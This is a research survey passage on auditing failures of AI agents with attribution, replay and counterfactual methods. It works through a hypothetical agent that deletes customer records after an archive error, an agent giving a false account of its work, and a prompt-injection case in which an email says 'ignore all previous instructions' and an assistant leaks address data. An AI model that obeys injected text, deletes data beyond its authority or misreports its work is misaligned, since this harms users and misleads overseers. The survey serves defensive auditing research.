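In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four alterations changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. With a method that masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Three of the four correlations are described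 as insignificant in the paper's text, but only one is insignificant in its table.

Altering the displayed score hurt the agent's play, so the score did matter to the agent. But the saliency map looked nearly the same whether the agent played well or died early, so it could not show how the agent used the score. Similarly, shading on the word "unavailable" in the deletion run would suggest to an auditor that the word affected the output, but would not show what the agent would have done if the archive tool had returned something else.

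The other Amidar case tested an impression from watching the game, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer and farther away and found correlations between distance and saliency of between −0.07 and 0.04, none distinguishable from chance. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for proposing explanations but cannot establish them. They tested only one network design, without memory, on two games, so their results cannot show how often saliency would mislead an auditor of a language agent.

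### Feature scores on judged traces

Chaduvula and colleagues extend the argument to language agents and conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in agent runs. They first tested these methods on a task that suits them, classifying whether job adverts are for IT positions. They perturbed the adverts and measured how closely the rankings of important words agreed, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. This stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a method can return the same wrong ranking every time.

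Chaduvula and colleagues collected 50 agent runs on airline customer-service tasks, using OpenAI's o4-mini, and 33 on web tasks, using GPT-4.1. GPT-5, acting as a judge, received each trace without the outcome and flagged six kinds of violation. To apply attribution to these results, they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and computed Shapley-based scores for its predictions.

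| Violation in the airline runs | Failed runs with the flag | Successful runs with the flag | Shapley-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Intent alignment | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Plan adherence | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |
| Error recovery | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Tool choice | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Tool correctness | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |

State-tracking violations, in which the agent's picture of the task drifts from the facts, show the largest gap in success rate. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. This is some evidence that auditors should look for mismatches between what an agent assumed and what was true.

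The experiment does not show that token-level saliency fails on agents, because Chaduvula and colleagues never ran it on the agents' own contexts. Their Shapley-based scores explain the regression. In a linear model, the score of flag $i$ in one run is simply

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight the regression gives the flag, $x_i$ is 1 or 0, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the flag's average over the reference runs. Such a score can only restate how the flags relate to success across runs, so its failure to locate an error in a particular run was inevitable. The table also averages the scores' absolute values, which hides their direction. Tool correctness scores almost as high as state tracking, although the judge flagged it more often in successful runs.

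The flags are also not state-level attributions, because each one records a judgment of the agent's conduct rather than a fact about its environment that an auditor could change. According to the paper's abstract, state-tracking violations reduce the probability of success by 49%, but nobody intervened to prevent a violation and see whether the run then succeeded. Difficult tasks could cause both the violations and the failures. Even without the official outcome, the judge's flags may also have been influenced by signs in the trace that a run was going badly. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the flags mainly support correlational conclusions.

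The counts are also inconsistent. All the airline percentages fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but another table in the paper lists 22 and 28. If three failed runs were miscounted as successes, the state-tracking rate would be between 45% and 59% for failed runs and between 11% and 21% for successful ones, so a gap would remain. A more serious concern is that the gap may be due to chance. The flag appears in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. If it had no connection with failure, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). With six kinds of violation to compare, one such gap is not very surprising.

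The web results are weaker still, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The paper reports an accuracy of 17.39%, but these counts give 6%. The judge flagged the wrong choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in neither successful run, so Chaduvula and colleagues describe it as a decisive error. But even if the flag were equally common in successful runs, there would be about a 27% chance of it appearing in neither of the two.

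### Token scores on long contexts

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did compute token scores on agents' contexts. They collected 300 failures of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the agent benchmark GAIA2, where the input averaged 12,374 tokens. For each failure they looked for the earliest token at which the run went wrong and for a better alternative. They then explained the gap between the raw scores, or logits, that the model gave the two:

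$$\Delta \ell = \ell(t_{\text{wrong}}) - \ell(t_{\text{better}})$$

A modified backward pass divides this gap among the input tokens. Input tokens with positive scores pushed the model toward the wrong output token, and those with negative scores pushed it toward the better one. In the deletion run, an auditor could use this method to ask why the agent wrote the name of the delete tool instead of starting a message to the employee.

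Only 17% of the GAIA2 failures, about 51 runs, met the conditions for analysis, mainly that replacing the wrong token with the better one put the run back on a correct course. Tan and colleagues judged that the heatmap alone was enough to identify the problem in most of these runs. Across their benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the input. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens stopped the model from choosing the wrong token, so the scores did identify text that affected the choice. But the 17% are the cases that best suit the method. Failures that build up over several steps may be common in long agent runs, and the researchers leave these to future work.

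Simpler gradient scores can fail badly on long inputs. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted short texts that caused a model to give a wrong answer in documents averaging between 10,600 and 18,400 words. Because they knew which texts were responsible, they could check each method's answer. They divided the documents into 100-word passages, added up the token gradients in each, and did the same test with methods that rerun the model on parts of the document. Precision is the share of the five top-ranked passages that contained planted text:

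| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 0.93–0.98 | 1,703–4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |

About six of the 100 to 190 passages in a typical document contained planted text, so picking passages at random would give a precision of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. The gradient scores were barely better than that. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. Removing one passage at a time did poorly because the planted text appeared five times, and removing one copy changed little while the others remained. Shapley values handled the copies well but took up to 71 minutes per output. TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages, discarding the lowest-scoring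 ones and splitting the rest until single passages remain.

These were documents with a question attached, not records of agents at work. Gradients did much better on agent traces in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark consists of questions about simulated agent runs, such as which policy governed an action or where the value of a parameter came from. The runs have a median of 23 steps before the action in question. A model drafted the reference answers, and people checked them. The method has to rank the earlier parts of the run, ideally with the true source first. It scores 1 for a run if the true source is first, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on.

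Plain gradients, summed over the tokens in each part, scored an average of 0.41 to 0.48 on three small open models. A random order of about 40 parts, the typical number here, would average about 0.11. Removing one part at a time scored 0.45 to 0.56. Liu and colleagues improved the gradient method mainly by making it explain the choice between the actual action and an alternative that left out the detail in question, and by giving extra weight to tokens related to the auditor's question. These changes raised the scores to between 0.57 and 0.69. The improved method used two forward passes and one backward pass and took two to three seconds, compared with about 10 to 13 seconds for the removal method.

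Contrasting the action with an alternative was the more consistent of the two improvements. An action such as canceling a flight has several parts, and the reason for canceling may be in a different place from the booking number. When Liu and colleagues kept the run and the action the same but stopped specifying which parameter they were asking about, the average score on 40 runs fell from 0.52 to 0.23. A heatmap that explains the whole action may therefore mix the explanations for its different parts.

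The method remained weak at tracing information to its origin. The full system, which combines three small models and uses a fourth to settle disagreements, found the correct source for 64.5% of questions overall, compared with 60.4% when Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly. But on questions about where a parameter originated, it was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Claude. In 73.3% of these errors, it chose a later mention of the information. In one run, a ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12, but the method selected step 17, where the agent had reused it. Similarly, the method could select an agent's written plan instead of the outdated page the plan was based on.

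These scores also may not describe the agent that acted. Liu and colleagues computed them on separate small models, because outsiders often have no access to an agent's weights. Some of the small models ranked sources better than the acting model did, even though they would seldom have taken the same action. Using separate models makes the method practical for closed models, but their better rankings suggest that the scores pick out text relevant to the action, whether or not that text influenced the agent. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not establish causes inside the acting model.

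Other researchers use attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when computing the next one. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses these weights to trace outputs to passages in long contexts and reports significantly better performance than earlier methods. But a token can receive attention without changing the output, and Chaduvula and colleagues caution that attention is not in general a faithful explanation.

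Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for the thousands of tokens in an agent's context, so *TokenShapley* (2025) defines an easier game. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), the method compares the model's internal state for each output token with its internal states for the context tokens and divides credit based on how close they are. The resulting Shapley values measure similarity. They do not predict what the agent would have done without a given token, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

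Memory limits can also remove the relevant text before scoring begins. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses attention in a method for locating failures, but limits the input to 8,192 tokens and drops the oldest steps of longer runs until the rest fits. The average GAIA2 context in Tan and colleagues' study would exceed this limit by half. The analysis of a long run could therefore omit an instruction page read at the start, even if that page shaped the agent's later actions.

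Few studies have yet directly tested token scores on long agent runs. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,351 annotated traces, but both of its baseline methods score whole components, such as a tool result, rather than individual tokens. One of these baselines follows Qian and colleagues.

### What token scores offer an auditor

The best argument for token scores is that the auditor doesn't need to decide in advance what might have mattered. A state-level analysis can credit only the variables someone thought to list, while token scores cover the whole context. In the Amidar case, a researcher listing the state variables that guide a player through a maze would probably include the enemies and the walls but not the displayed score. The saliency map highlighted the score, and changing it then confirmed that it affected the agent's play.

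Token scores can also show that a model failed to use information it had. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, which did not involve an agent, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and a small model used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had almost no influence against the error, but in a larger model it clearly counted against writing a comma. A list of facts about the environment would show only that the instruction was present. Token scores can therefore help an auditor distinguish a missing warning from one the model failed to act on.

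An auditor can also compute gradient scores in seconds, using only the recorded text and a model to run it through, without access to the original database or tools. When a company has kept the text of a failed run but no copy of its systems as they were at the time, token scores may be among the few tests still available.

They still require the auditor to choose which output to explain, which alternative to compare it with, and how to combine the scores of the tokens in a passage. Liu and colleagues found that adjusting the plain gradient sums for length raised the average ranking score from 0.45 to 0.57 on one model and lowered it from 0.41 to 0.37 on another. An auditor can reduce the risk of being misled by treating a highlighted passage as a possible cause, then testing it by changing the corresponding fact in a replay.

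## Experiments that remove or change documents, memories and tools

An agent's context consists of messages, retrieved memories, documents and tool results. Each component corresponds to an event that an auditor can find in the trace. Even a long run may have only a few dozen components, compared with thousands of tokens, so researchers can add, remove or rewrite them one at a time and measure how the agent's behavior changes.

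### Adding one component at a time

To score the components of a run, Qian and colleagues give the model the history in stages. After each stage, they compute the probability that the model assigns to the action under study. If $C_{\leq i}$ is the history up to component $i$ and $a_T$ is the action, the component's score is

$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_{\leq i}) - \log p(a_T \mid C_{\leq i-1})$$

Suppose the probability of the delete call in the deletion run is 0.10 before the agent opens the instruction page, 0.50 after it reads the page, and 0.90 after the archive error arrives. The page scores $\ln(0.50/0.10) \approx 1.61$ and the error scores $\ln(0.90/0.50) \approx 0.59$. If the error had come first and raised the probability only to 0.20, the error would have scored 0.69 and the page 1.50. The final context holds the same information either way, but the scores depend on which component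 arrived first. Shapley values avoid this dependence by averaging over orders, but this requires many more model calls.

Keeping the real order helps when an agent repeats information. The instruction page gets credit when it first appears, and a plan that the agent copies from it gets credit only for what the plan adds. But the method scores the whole action, including its arguments. The delete call lists 4,000 record numbers, and the model could hardly produce that exact list before seeing the search result that contains them. The search result would therefore get a very high score, although it doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the records.

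Within the highest-scoring components, Qian and colleagues score each sentence $s$ for necessity and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid C) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s), \qquad \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the history up to and including the component that contains the sentence, and $C \setminus s$ is the same history without the sentence. The final score is the sum of the two. Because $\log p(a_T \mid C)$ appears once with each sign, it cancels, which leaves

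$$\log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s)$$

The combined score thus compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given everything else. If the delete call had a probability of 0.05 given only the page's sentence about failed archiving, and 0.15 given the rest of the history, the sentence would score $\ln(0.05/0.15) \approx -1.10$. Negative scores are fine because the method only ranks sentences against one another.

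In one test case, a user asks a personal assistant with access to private emails to read the latest email about a project. The email contains an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's Amazon address data to an outsider, and the assistant obeys. The tool result containing the email received the decisive component score, and the planted instruction scored highest among its sentences.

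In a case about memory, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself was the highest-scoring component, and the top sentence was the user's statement that the laptop had helped them earn $800. The scores can also expose an agent's false account of its work. In another case, the agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual. The user's request scored highest, not the search results, which suggests that the agent had expanded the user's description of the report.

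### How well the sentence scores performed

Qian and colleagues compared their sentence score with two other removal methods. Leave-one-out uses only the drop in probability when one sentence is missing. ContextCite deletes many random sets of sentences and fits a simple linear model to the results,

$$\log \frac{p(a_T)}{1 - p(a_T)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

where the left-hand side is the log-odds of the action, $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. Unlike leave-one-out, ContextCite sometimes deletes both copies of a duplicated statement, so it can give each of them part of the credit.

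The test used eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qian and colleagues designed seven of the cases and took one from an existing benchmark. Their score ranked a correct sentence first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages fit 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the methods differ by two passages, which could easily be due to chance. The results for gradient saliency can't be compared fairly because they leave out the long runs on which it ran out of memory.

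The correct answers were sentences that five people had all independently marked as likely contributors to the action. Their agreement makes the answers more consistent but doesn't show that the sentences caused the action. In the email case, any reader would mark the planted instruction. If a model had instead relied on something a reader would overlook, a method that correctly identified it would lose points. Qian and colleagues did not rerun the agents without the marked sentences to see whether they acted differently. Their test also starts with components already selected by the first stage, so it doesn't measure how often the component score selects the right ones.

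### Removing tools

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies Shapley values to the tools an agent can use. The method runs the agent with all its tools, then again with various subsets. The value of a subset $S$ is the similarity between the two responses,

$$v(S) = \mathrm{sim}(r_S, r_{\text{all}})$$

where another model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A tool scores highly if the response changes a great deal when the tool is missing. The method always tests the removal of each tool alone, then samples some of the other subsets. With eight tools and half of those subsets, it needs about 130 runs instead of 256. At the same sampling rate, twenty tools would need more than 500,000 runs, so an auditor would have to sample far more sparsely.

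Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on arithmetic, stock price and encyclopedia questions. In one experiment, the agent had three relevant tools and four irrelevant ones, such as a music player. The expected tool scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools, and ranked first on six of seven questions. Removing the top-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original response by 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05. But the scores already include the effect of removing each tool, measured the same way, so the removal result is largely guaranteed.

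Similarity between responses is a poor measure for an agent that acts on its environment. In the deletion run, the agent might report "I have cleared out the inactive accounts" whether it had archived the records or deleted them. Removing the delete tool would then barely change the response, so the tool would score near zero. An auditor could instead measure an outcome, such as the number of records lost, but would need a copy of the database for each of the 130 runs.

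Removing a tool also changes two things at once, because its description disappears from the context and the agent can no longer use it. If the agent behaves differently, the auditor can't tell whether the description had prompted the action or the tool had made it possible. Leaving the description in place but having the database reject the call would separate these effects. It would also match what happens when a company withdraws a permission but leaves the tool visible.

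An improvement from a tool can be partly due to extra attempts. In *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, Ammanamanchi compared different kinds of feedback for agents that write computer-checked mathematical proofs. With error messages from the proof checker, the agents solved 5 to 8 of 100 problems across four runs, compared with none for a single attempt. But taking the best of eight attempts solved 3, so the error messages can account for only the remaining 2 to 5.

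### Separating the user's request from outside content

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's tool call comes from the user's request or from an instruction hidden in a web page or email. Before each call takes effect, the program intercepts it, rewrites the outside content the agent has read, and runs the model again. If the model still proposes an equivalent call, the program allows it. Otherwise, it blocks the call and returns a warning that tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

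The rewriting is meant to keep information while weakening commands. Another model converts structured data, which can resemble a tool request, into ordinary sentences and puts instructions in the third person. For example, a command to send a report becomes a statement that someone should send it, according to the text. A stricter setting also removes justifications, such as a claim that the task requires a payment.

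In the second run, the agent's earlier actions stay unchanged and the model generates only the next one. If the model replanned the task from the start, small differences would accumulate, and a mismatch might have nothing to do with the rewritten content. To decide whether two calls are equivalent, the program compares the tool names and then the arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

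He and colleagues tested the method on 92 ordinary tasks and 882 attacks. Without the defense, the most successful of the four attack types worked 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% on Llama 3.3 70B. With the defense, none of the four succeeded on either model. The researchers had planted the malicious instructions, so they knew what had caused the harmful calls. This makes the results firmer evidence of correct attribution than agreement among readers. Attackers who knew the defense and could try 200 times per case still succeeded in four of 61 cases on Gemini and six of 61 on Llama.

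The method also blocks some legitimate calls. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's success rate without any attack fell by about 20% because its proposals varied between the two runs. Response times roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama, and Llama's input tokens doubled.

In the deletion run, this test would probably not have identified the outdated page as the problem, because the method looks for instructions and does not check whether the content is true. The rewritten page would still say that the nightly backup keeps a copy. If the agent deleted the records because it believed this, it would propose the same call again and the program would allow it.

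*AgentSentry* (2026) varies the user's request as well as the tool content. It reruns the model in four combinations, using either the original request or a fixed placeholder, and either the original tool content or a cleaned version. If the model makes a harmful call with the placeholder and the original content, but not with the placeholder and the cleaned content, then the tool content was enough to produce the call without the user's request.

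The apparent source of a statement can also change how a model treats it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory, without changing the wording. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A heatmap over the words of the claim would not show this effect unless it also covered the markers that identify who is speaking.

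### Changing the fact instead of the text

All the methods so far, apart from removing tools, change what the model reads and leave the environment alone. To test a state variable, the auditor has to change the fact itself and let the environment produce whatever text follows from it. The two kinds of test answer different questions about the deletion run:

| Change | What the agent reads before the delete call | Environment | What the test shows |
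|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the error message from the context | Different | Same | Whether the message affected the next action |
| Repair the archive service and rerun from before the archive call | Different | Different | Whether a working archive would have saved the records |
| Switch on the backup and repeat the run | Same | Different | Whether the company could have recovered the records |
| Withdraw the delete permission and repeat the call | Same | Different | Whether the database would have refused |

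For the last two rows, the auditor doesn't need to run the model again. The agent has already chosen its action, so the auditor can send the recorded delete call to a copy of the database with different settings. This takes little compute and avoids the model's randomness. The auditor does need to run the model to find out what the agent would do after a refusal, since it might report the problem or look for another way to delete the records.

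Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that when the auditor edits an event in the agent's history but keeps the environment fixed, the test measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. If the event also changed the environment, the edited history may contradict it. For example, if the auditor erases the deletion of customer records from the history but leaves the records missing, the agent would search for customer records that no longer exist, a situation that could not have arisen without the deletion. To measure the event's full effect, the auditor has to restart the run from a point before the event, or change the history and the environment together.

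In *ChainSWE* (2026), coding agents repaired a series of bugs in the same collection of program files. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the files to a correct state before each repair, and 36.5% when the agents had to work with the files as earlier repairs had left them. *ChainSWE* attributes 48% of the later failures to the inherited files. This is strong evidence that the state of the files mattered, but the experiment treats all the files as a single variable. To find which earlier repair caused a failure, an auditor would have to undo the repairs separately and run the agent again each time.

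Such experiments are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One classification found a single paper that restored a working environment partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and another found three. Shah's replay tool can sample an action again, force a different one, replace a tool result, edit the context or substitute another model. But replacing a tool result changes only the message the agent receives, not the environment. If an auditor replaces "service unavailable" with "archived successfully" while the archive is still down, the agent will find no archived records when it checks.

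An auditor who can't restart the environment may have to use a model of it instead. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses this approach to estimate what an agent would have done and reported if the user had phrased a request differently. The calculation uses the real language model but approximates the environment with equations, so the estimate can be wrong even if the simulated agent behaves exactly like the original.

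### Random variation between runs

A single rerun shows little, because an agent may act differently even when nothing has changed. In *AttriGuard*, He and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable output and fixed the random seeds wherever possible, but results still varied occasionally. They suspect that the companies hosting the models sent requests to different computers or configurations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four calls they could compare produced the same output. A model on a server they controlled reproduced its output on all 34 calls.

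An auditor needs more reruns to detect a smaller effect. A handful is enough to detect a fall in the chance of deletion from 0.90 to 0.20. The auditor needs about 200 runs with the change and 200 without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 at the 5% significance level.

The runs without the change also show whether the agent would have succeeded on a second try anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) make this comparison in a simulated online retailer. They restore the state before a chosen step and let the agent continue from there, five times with one action replaced and five times with the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. They began with 78 failures that had recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts, but discarded 16 because the agent succeeded in at least two of the five replays with its original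 action, so even a useless change could have appeared to fix them.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends changing only one declared factor after restoring a saved state, but cautions that this is not enough to establish a cause. The researcher also has to specify the number of repeats, how the conditions were assigned and what else might explain a difference.

### Saving enough of the environment

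A replay starts from a saved copy of the environment, or *snapshot*, and it is easy to leave something out of it. In a physics simulation, *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) saves objects' positions, their speeds and how long they have been touching, because some tasks require contact for a certain time. *WhatIf* (2026), a tool for simulating groups of agents, saves each agent's position, prompt history and counters after every round, so that a user can return to any round, change something and continue.

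Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how an incomplete snapshot can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. Each restored copy matched its snapshot. But when 5% of tool calls failed, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and when 20% failed, it differed in 20 states. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position, so the failures occurred at different points. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 continuations matched.

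The auditor has to compare a restored copy with the original run. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because the five copies of each state matched and were all wrong in the same way. Canale and Soulis check a copy against the original run by repeating every recorded action before the chosen step and confirming that each tool returns the same result, byte for byte.

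The mismatches may not always matter. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, a fixed program replaced the language model and retried failed calls, and the final result was the same in all 24 states. They did not measure whether the mismatches would change a real agent's actions. Such mismatches could easily do so in the deletion run, because a failed archive call led the agent to consider deletion.

### Implausible contexts

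Removing text can create a context that no real run would produce. The sufficiency score of Qian and colleagues uses a single sentence without the user request or tool descriptions. Deleting a tool result leaves a tool call with no response. A model may react to the odd context, so a change in its behavior doesn't necessarily show that the missing information mattered. The altered game screens that Atrey and colleagues criticized have a similar problem. Replacing the outdated page with a current one avoids it, because the agent could really have received the current page.

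An edit can also change too little. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. Altering the list of available elements did not change an agent's choice if the chosen element also appeared in its history. When the researchers removed the valid action the agent had chosen, the agent invented an element in only 38% of cases, and the run diverged within one step. An auditor who wants to remove a fact from an agent's context has to find every place it occurs, including the agent's own notes.

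### Actions that cannot be undone

Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. *AttriGuard* and *AgentSentry* avoid side effects by generating the model's next action without carrying it out, so they can run alongside a live agent. They can show what the agent would have attempted, but not what would have happened afterwards. Canale and Soulis can repeat refunds and order cancellations only because their retailer is simulated.

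A company can prepare for such tests by saving a copy of its database and settings at the start of each run. The retailer in the deletion run had switched off its nightly backup, so the auditor would have no customer records to restore. The auditor could still fill a test database with invented customers, recreate the outdated page, the archive failure and the permission, and run the agent there. This would be a new run under similar conditions. The auditor could use it to estimate how often such an agent deletes records, but not to reconstruct exactly what happened in the original run.

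## Experiments on finding the failing step from execution records

The experiments described so far start with a known action and look for its causes. In a long run, the auditor may first have to find that action. The harmful call in the deletion run is obvious, but many failed runs end in a wrong answer after dozens of steps, any of which might have caused it. Researchers have given language models the traces of such runs and asked them to identify the step that caused the failure. In a few experiments, they also varied how much of the record the model received.

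### Two definitions of the decisive error

Researchers call the step they are looking for the *decisive error*, and they define it in two ways. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, take it to be the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $i$. Then the decisive step is

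$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which failure is unavoidable. In the same notation, this is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau_{\leq t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \text{ for every feasible } \tau' \,\}$$

where $\tau_{\leq t}$ is the recorded run up to step $t$ and $\tau'$ is a possible continuation.

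Suppose that in the deletion run the agent reads the outdated page at step 2, writes the plan "If archiving fails, delete" at step 3, receives the archive error at step 4 and calls the delete tool at step 5. Under the first definition, the failing step is step 3, because the records would have survived if the agent had planned to stop and report the failure. Under the second, it is step 5, because the agent could still have abandoned its plan after the archive error, and failure became unavoidable only when it called the delete tool. An auditor using the first definition would therefore examine the agent's planning, while one using the second would examine the lack of any check before a deletion.

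Whether a step is fatal depends on the environment's state. The delete call, for example, was fatal only because the company had no working backup. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) defines a web agent's run as recoverable if some sequence of actions, starting from the browser's underlying state, would still complete the task within the remaining step limit. If the task was solvable at the start and the environment is deterministic, every failed run has exactly one first fatal step, because a run that has become unrecoverable cannot become recoverable again.

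Taken literally, the second definition often picks a very late step, because an agent that has noted down a wrong date can usually look it up again until it submits its answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider each component's role. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because checking was its job. The first definition doesn't work when no single correction rescues the run, which can happen because an agent that avoids one error may make another later.

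In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe a real run where the choice of definition matters. An earlier benchmark had marked the failing step as one where the coordinating agent ran into trouble with a web-browsing agent. The coordinator recovered by switching to a file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only when the system later invented details about a file. The earlier label could still be correct under the first definition if fixing that step would have prevented the later error.

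Even with an agreed definition, people do not always pick the same step. Chen and colleagues used three annotators, all experienced with such systems. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible component, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An automated diagnosis can therefore differ from the benchmark's step without being wrong.

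### Who&When and later methods

Barke and colleagues' example used Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that became the usual starting point for this research. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language agents. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with a hand-designed team. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents.

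The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a model. *All-at-once* gives the model the whole log. *Step-by-step* reveals one step at a time and asks whether it contains the error, stopping at the first yes. *Binary search* asks which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. Liao and colleagues compare these prompts with later methods, including their own, EMFA, and CHIEF, which arranges the steps in a causal graph. None of the methods received the correct answer to the agents' task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

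| Method | Agent, hand-designed teams | Step, hand-designed teams | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All-at-once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the assembled teams, all three prompts were worse than chance at finding the failing step. Better models help somewhat. Over all 184 runs, the step-by-step prompt's accuracy is about 14%, calculated from the table, while *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% for the same prompt with three other models.

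EMFA first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It traces these links back from the wrong answer to find where an error entered and whether a later step corrected it. Separately, it looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches yield at most four candidates. A language model then predicts which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, without replaying the run to test this.

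EMFA beat CHIEF on the hand-designed teams by two runs out of 58. It did best with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With three newer models, it found only about 40% of the failing steps on the assembled teams, so its prompts and rules may suit GPT-4o in particular. Still, EMFA did much better than the original prompts by tracing how information moved between steps.

### Planted errors

Expert labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so researchers have also created failures whose cause they know. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor from 2026, exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs. *AgenTracer* labeled its examples by injecting faults and replaying failed runs, then trained a small diagnostic model on them. On the same dataset,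 *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained model found the exact step in 63.3% of runs, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier method and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model.

However, a planted error can be easy to recognize without understanding the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that counts the words in each step separately. It cannot detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent claiming to have found a book that an earlier step reported missing. On 311 runs of a text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*, the classifier still identified the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, identified it in 58.8%.

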